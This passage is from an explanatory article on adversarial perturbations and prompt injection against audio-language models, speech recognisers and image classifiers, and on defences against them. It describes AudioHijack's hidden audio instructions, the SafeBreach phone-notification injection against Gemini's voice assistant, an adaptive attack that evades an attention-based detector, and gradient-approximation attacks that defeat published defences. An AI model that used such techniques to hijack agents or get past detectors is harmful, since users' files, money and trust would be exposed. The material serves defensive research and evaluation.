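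Whether it does is unknown, because no people took part in the experiments. The researchers relied on computed measures of quality, including an average signal-to-noise ratio of about 29 to 30 dB. They calculated this ratio, like their PESQ score, against a copy that already had reverberation, so the added echo did not count as noise. If that echo had a tenth of the recording's energy, the ratio against the untouched original would be only about 10 dB, however small the rest of the perturbation was. For the additive attacks in the same comparison, all the added sound counted as noise, so AudioHijack's reported advantage of 3 to 7 dB over the better of them does not establish that it is harder to hear.

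The press reports also describe a hypothetical scenario in which a podcast plays near a smart speaker. The paper includes no test with a loudspeaker and microphone, and leaves phones and smart speakers to future work. Because perturbations often fail in real rooms, its results support a narrower scenario, in which the recording reaches the model as a file or digital stream.

### The defences they tried

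The researchers first warned the model in its prompt about hidden instructions and gave examples. For four of the six behaviours, this lowered the attacks' success rate by less than seven percentage points. They also asked the model to check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This check caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless recordings. It mostly missed refusals and false claims that the model could not hear, which look like ordinary replies.

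Another way to detect an attack is to disturb the recording and see whether the model's output changes, on the theory that perturbations are fragile. Hiding some of the audio tokens gave detection scores between 0.71 and 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Filtering, resampling and similar changes to the sound all scored below 0.6.

The best detector was a simple classifier trained on the model's attention, which altered recordings draw away from the user's request. It caught 93% of altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. The researchers then ran an adaptive attack designed to shift attention less. Detection fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

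### How likely is real use?

The papers on these attacks and the press coverage of AudioHijack describe researchers' demonstrations and document no criminal use. This is only weak evidence that none has occurred, because an attacker's command can look like an ordinary request in an assistant's records. The Burger King advertisement shows that outsiders will use other people's assistants, but it relied on plain speech.

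These attacks are a concern mainly because assistants can now do more in response to sound from more sources. The AudioHijack paper points to meeting assistants, which take in audio from every participant, and to personal agents that fetch recordings from websites and messages on their own. An attacker can prepare a recording without knowing what the user will ask, and reuse it on everyone whose agent runs a related model. Computing one took about half an hour for the smallest model. A user who listens to the recording may notice nothing wrong, whereas anyone who looks for hidden text can see it.

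Most criminals, however, have easier methods. AudioHijack requires the weights of a related model, a victim who submits the recording, and an agent with useful permissions that acts without asking. If nobody will listen to the recording, the attacker has little reason to hide the instruction and can simply speak it, provided the model follows spoken instructions. Text is often easier still. *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the security company SafeBreach manipulated Gemini's voice assistant with specially written phone notifications, without altering any sound. Google had responded in November 2025 by improving its content filters. The phishing pages that NIST describes also suggest that real attackers prefer simple methods when they work.

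Perturbations are therefore most useful to an attacker in the fairly narrow case where a person hears the recording and a model with broad permissions acts on it. That case will become more common as people connect audio-language models to their email and files. Requiring confirmation before sensitive actions would limit the damage from every attack in this section, but users have to know what they are confirming. In one version of SafeBreach's attack, the real question was inside a link that Gemini did not read aloud, so a user who said yes to a harmless question approved something else.

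## Which defences work, and how well?

Training an image classifier on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, is the best-tested way to make it resist small perturbations. Even so, the strongest CIFAR-10 classifier on the main public leaderboard gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. Many defences that seemed to do better failed against attacks designed to defeat them. Researchers have tested fewer defences for speech recognisers, and often only against attackers who did not know about them.

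### Training on adversarial examples

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed every image as harmfully as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The maximum inside the brackets is an untargeted attack, and the minimum outside is training. Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with PGD. For each batch of images, they computed adversarial examples against the current network and updated the parameters on those examples, with the correct labels. They had to compute new perturbations for every update because the ones that fool the network change as it learns.

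Adversarial training has to use a strong attack. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested an ImageNet network that other researchers had trained on single-step adversarial examples. The network was 69% accurate under FGSM, but only 5% under an iterative version of FGSM and 2% under DeepFool.

Training against strong attacks is slow because each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. With seven steps, the number Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, training takes about eight times as long as ordinary training. Faster methods exist, but they produce somewhat less robust models.

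RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended classifiers with AutoAttack and lowers a score if another attack reduces accuracy further. The table shows its April 2026 results for an L-infinity budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest known attack.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
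|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, highest robust accuracy | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100, highest robust accuracy | 75.22% | 42.66% |

The best CIFAR-10 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Its developers trained it on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number of images in the original training set. They predict that larger models and more data will raise robust accuracy only slowly, to a limit near 90%. They estimate that people would do no better, because some perturbations of this size change what the tiny pictures show.

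### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unperturbed inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary ones. The robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet than the same architectures without adversarial training, where that accuracy was known, all under L-infinity budgets. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models did better than the CIFAR-10 average but were still 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

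Robust networks may be less accurate on ordinary images because they can't use non-robust features, which are patterns that help classify those images but that an attacker can reverse. MixedNUTS recovers most of the lost accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary, more accurate one. It is slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary model in the table, but its robust accuracy is four points lower than the leader's.

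Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. A network trained with an L-infinity budget gains only limited robustness to changes measured by other norms, and a buyer can infer little from the scores above about robustness to stickers, rotations or larger changes.

### Parseval networks

A network could also resist perturbations if none of its layers enlarges them much. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) tried to train networks to have this property.

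A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. This stretches some directions more than others, and the largest stretching factor is the matrix's largest singular value, s. If the input changes by δ, the output therefore changes by at most s · ‖δ‖₂. Common activation functions, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero, do not enlarge the change. For a plain chain of K layers, the factors multiply:

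‖change in output‖₂ ≤ s₁ · s₂ · … · s_K · ‖δ‖₂

Ten layers that each have a largest singular value of 2 could enlarge a perturbation 1,024 times, but the perturbation cannot grow if the largest singular value of each layer is 1.

Cisse and colleagues kept the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of length 1. A matrix with exactly this property is a Parseval tight frame, and all its singular values are 1. After each ordinary training update, they made a small correction:

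W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This changes a singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which raises values below 1 and lowers values above it. With β = 0.1, 1.2 becomes about 1.15 and 0.8 becomes about 0.83. They used a much smaller β, 0.0003 for CIFAR-10, and repeated the correction throughout training. Convolutional layers also need rescaling because they use each input value several times. Where a network normally adds the outputs of two branches, they took a weighted average, because a sum could double the perturbation.

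The bound on the output also limits the loss. If Λ is the largest factor by which the whole network can enlarge a perturbation, an attacker with an L2 budget of ε can raise the usual training loss by at most √2 · Λ · ε. This bound is weak for the budgets on RobustBench. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.74. Even with Λ = 1, the bound allows the loss to rise by 2.46, enough to cut the probability of the correct label from 90% to 8%. Cisse and colleagues also left the last layer out of the constraint and controlled it with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

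The table gives the networks' accuracy against FGSM perturbations whose L2 length is 1% or about 2.2% of the image's (signal-to-noise ratios of 40 and 33 dB).

| Dataset and perturbation | Ordinary network | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 76.6% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 1% | 44.6% | 55.4% |
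| CIFAR-100, 2.2% | 34.5% | 41.2% |

Parseval networks gained some robustness without losing accuracy on unperturbed images, which is unusual. But adversarial training helped far more against the larger perturbation, raising the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 67.2% to 84.9%. Adding the Parseval constraint to adversarial training made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 (84.5%) but reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 51.8% to 39.6%. These figures probably overstate robustness, because an iterative attack would do more damage than FGSM.

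### Cleaning the image first

Cisse also worked with Guo and colleagues on a defence that changes the image before the network classifies it. They hoped to disturb the perturbation while leaving the picture recognisable, and tested five transformations:

- Cropping and rescaling: the network classifies 30 random crops, and the defender averages the results.
- Bit-depth reduction: the defender rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels.
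- JPEG compression, which discards fine detail.
- Total variance minimisation: the defender keeps a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the smoothest image that fits them.
- Image quilting: the defender replaces each small patch with a similar one from a database of a million patches of clean photographs.

Quilting seems especially hard to defeat because the finished image contains no pixels from the attacker. But the attacker still influences which patches the defender chooses.

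Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, which classified 76% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. Without a defence, the attacks nearly always succeeded. Their best system combined several image transformations and used networks retrained on transformed images. It was about 71% accurate against attacks computed on the original ResNet-50. When attackers could compute gradients through the retrained networks but did not know about the transformations, accuracy was at most about 50%.

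Guo and colleagues argued that random transformations without usable gradients would be hard to attack, even by someone who knew about them. They also suggested similar methods for speech, such as rebuilding a spectrogram from clean pieces.

### Obfuscated gradients

A few months later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced the accuracy of the strongest of these defences to zero in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They also made the network output any label they chose, using the smallest perturbation size Guo and colleagues had considered.

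Athalye and colleagues got around missing gradients by approximating them. Rounding a pixel to one of eight levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but the rounded image still looks like the original. They therefore rounded the image in the forward pass and computed the gradient in the backward pass as if no rounding had taken place. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. They called the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For random transformations, they averaged the gradient over many random choices, as in expectation over transformation. They needed both techniques against quilting and total variance minimisation.

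A defence has obfuscated gradients if it withstands attack only because its gradients are useless to the attacker. The adversarial examples still exist, but gradient descent no longer finds them. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes: steps such as rounding, which have no useful gradient; randomness, which makes a single gradient unreliable; and very long computations, in which the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

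"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, all supposedly robust to white-box attack. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially. Adversarial training held up, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack could change each pixel value by up to about 8 levels on the 0–255 scale.

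One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. A network that combined it with adversarial training had appeared to be 80% accurate under attack, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone would have protected the network better, because the developers had trained the combined version against an attack that was too weak.

A researcher can often detect misleading gradients without designing a new attack. Gradients are probably misleading if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, or if a much larger budget does not raise the success rate. The test of Phi-3.5-Vision described earlier showed the last of these signs.

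### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Athalye and colleagues concluded that every new defence needs testing against an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. A single successful attack within the stated budget is enough to refute a claim of robustness. The random numbers a defence uses may stay secret, but the attacker should know how they are generated.

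RobustBench shows that standard tests still miss obfuscated gradients. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds a step that removes small variations in a trained network's internal signals. This appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Its developers had run an adaptive attack on a smaller network and still found a significant benefit. But when RobustBench added BPDA, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below the model's score without MeanSparse. VanillaBench still lists the model as the most robust, at 75.28%.

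Another entry added a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network and reached 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples computed on the original network reduced its accuracy to 64.20%. These transferred examples lowered accuracy more than attacks on the model itself, which is one of the warning signs above.

These cases are a reason for caution about *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100 at the same budget, without adversarial training. Both figures exceed the best on RobustBench. The defence is random, and the test appropriately used an attack that averaged gradients over 20 random draws. However, this was a standard attack with a fixed number of draws, and one designed for this defence might lower the accuracy further. If the accuracy holds up against such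 an attack, the result will be a substantial advance.

### AI agents as attackers

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert work, so researchers have begun to use AI agents for it. In AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini and colleagues released in March 2025, an agent must read a defence's code and compute adversarial examples that defeat it. One agent defeated 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research projects. A stronger model defeated 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Research code is often long, old and hard to run, which probably explains much of the difference between the two groups.

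These results come from models that are now well over a year old. Coding agents have improved greatly since, so the results are a poor guide to what an agent can do today, and the low success rate on real defences does not show that those defences are safe. Agents could also help defenders by attacking every new defence before it is published.

### A guarantee within a radius

If a defence survives even a good adaptive attack, that shows only that one search failed to find a perturbation that works. Randomised smoothing, by contrast, gives a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. The noise for each pixel value comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

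Suppose that the network gives the label "panda" to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier will still answer "panda" after any perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.32.

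The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates "panda" from everything else. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the panda side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the image, or 0.32. An attacker who moves the image that far puts it on the boundary, where half of the noisy copies have another label. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of the labels lets an attacker succeed with a smaller change.

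The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the stability of the answer. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, it will reliably keep making that mistake.
- The defender can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all have the same label, the largest radius that the defender can certify with 99.9% confidence at σ = 0.25 is about 0.95.
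- More noise gives larger radii but makes the pictures harder to classify.
- A small L2 radius allows very little change to every pixel at once. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 0.32 covers a uniform change of only a fifth of a brightness level, though it also covers a change of 81 levels to a single value.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5. Robustness is harder to prove for L-infinity budgets. One verified CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a proven accuracy of 32.24% at 8 levels, but classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Certificates are most useful where a small, definite guarantee matters more than high accuracy.

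### Defences for speech recognisers

Smoothing is harder to apply to speech because noisy copies of a recording can produce many different transcripts, and none may have a majority. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* combines noise with speech enhancement and a vote on the words of several transcripts. The strongest version withstood adaptive attacks with inaudible perturbations and failed only when the distortion was very high. This evidence is experimental, and the vote does not provide the kind of certificate available for images.

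Dompteur, a defence by Eisenhofer and colleagues, forces attackers to make their perturbations audible. The researchers modified the Kaldi recogniser to remove sound that people cannot hear and frequencies outside the main range of the human voice, roughly 300 to 5,000 Hz. They then trained it on the filtered speech.

Dompteur removes each component of the sound that does not exceed the masking threshold plus a margin Φ. In the earlier example, a loud tone raised the threshold at 1,100 Hz to 40 dB. With Φ = 0, Dompteur removes an added tone of 35 dB but keeps one of 45 dB. With Φ = 6, it removes both, along with some sound that people can hear.

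The researchers tested Dompteur against an attacker who knew every detail of the system and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. The attacker could still make the system output chosen sentences, but the adversarial examples contained an average of 24.33 dB of added noise, and 355 listeners could easily tell them from normal recordings. When the filtering was very aggressive, the researchers found no adversarial examples, but the recogniser also made more mistakes on ordinary speech.

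This is one of the more convincing defences for speech because its claim is modest and it was tested against a strong attacker. Its value depends on someone listening and becoming suspicious, so it does little for a system that processes recordings nobody hears.

Other defences resemble those for images. WaveGuard transforms a recording, for example by filtering it or rebuilding it from a compact description, and compares the transcripts before and after. A large difference suggests an attack. Its developers reported in 2021 that the versions that rebuild the sound from perceptual features withstood a white-box adaptive attacker. AudioPure adds noise to a recording, then recovers clean speech with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Its developers tested it under adaptive attacks, but on single spoken commands instead of full sentences.

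*Beyond Waveform Robustness*, from June 2026, compares several of these defences on a small Whisper model. The table gives word error rates on English audiobooks. VMI-FGSM is an iterative attack designed to transfer between models. The muting prefix is the one Raina and colleagues developed.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | WaveGuard | AudioPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
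| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% | 15.5% | 8.4% |
| VMI-FGSM | 78.8% | 30.3% | 55.4% | 42.4% |
| Muting prefix | 99.5% | 6.1% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| Voice-conversion attack | 75.4% | 71.3% | 57.0% | 70.9% |

The researchers computed every attack on the undefended model and then tried it on the defended ones, so none of the attacks was adaptive. Adversarial training looks very effective in the first four rows, and it worsens performance on unaltered speech by less than one percentage point. But the low error rates for PGD and the muting prefix do not show that either attack would fail if an attacker recomputed it with the defence in place.

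The last row shows the new attack, which uses techniques from voice conversion (making one person's speech sound like another's). An encoder trained on large amounts of speech turns the recording into a sequence of features, the attacker perturbs these features, and a network called a vocoder turns them back into speech. The perturbation's L2 norm can be at most a tenth of the features' L2 norm. The attacker adjusts the perturbation over 50 steps, using gradients that pass through both Whisper and the vocoder.

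The attack generates a new recording, so its samples can differ greatly from the original even where the speech sounds similar. Adversarial training had prepared the recogniser only for small changes to the waveform. Across four versions of adversarial training, the new attack caused an average word error rate of 69.9%, compared with 33.7% for VMI-FGSM. The two attacks were about equally effective against WaveGuard.

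The paper's Mandarin results for AudioPure are less reliable, because the character error rate is 27.7% for unaltered speech but only 6.0% for speech with the muting prefix, and an attack should not improve transcripts. The English results are enough to establish the main point, that robustness to small waveform changes does not carry over to other changes that preserve the words. But the attack is untargeted, so it does not show that someone could make an adversarially trained recogniser write a chosen sentence.

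### Limiting the damage

No defence described here stops all attacks, so the designer of a voice assistant or agent should assume that some will succeed. The safest restriction is to withhold permissions that the task does not need. A program that summarises meetings needs only to read a recording and write text. If it cannot send email or open links, an attacker who controls its output can falsify the summary but cannot use the program to send out the user's files.

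If an agent needs such permissions, it can ask the user before it sends a message, spends money or unlocks a door. Ordinary program code, not the model, should produce the request and show the actual recipient, amount or file, so that an attacker who controls the model cannot disguise the action. These requests have to be rare, because people who see them constantly tend to approve them without reading. Spending limits and a short delay in which the user can cancel give some protection when that happens.

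These measures are less useful when the wrong answer itself does the harm, as with a misread road sign or a false transcript used as evidence. In those cases the system needs a second source of information that the same perturbation cannot alter. A car can compare the sign with a map, and a person can listen to the recording before relying on the transcript.
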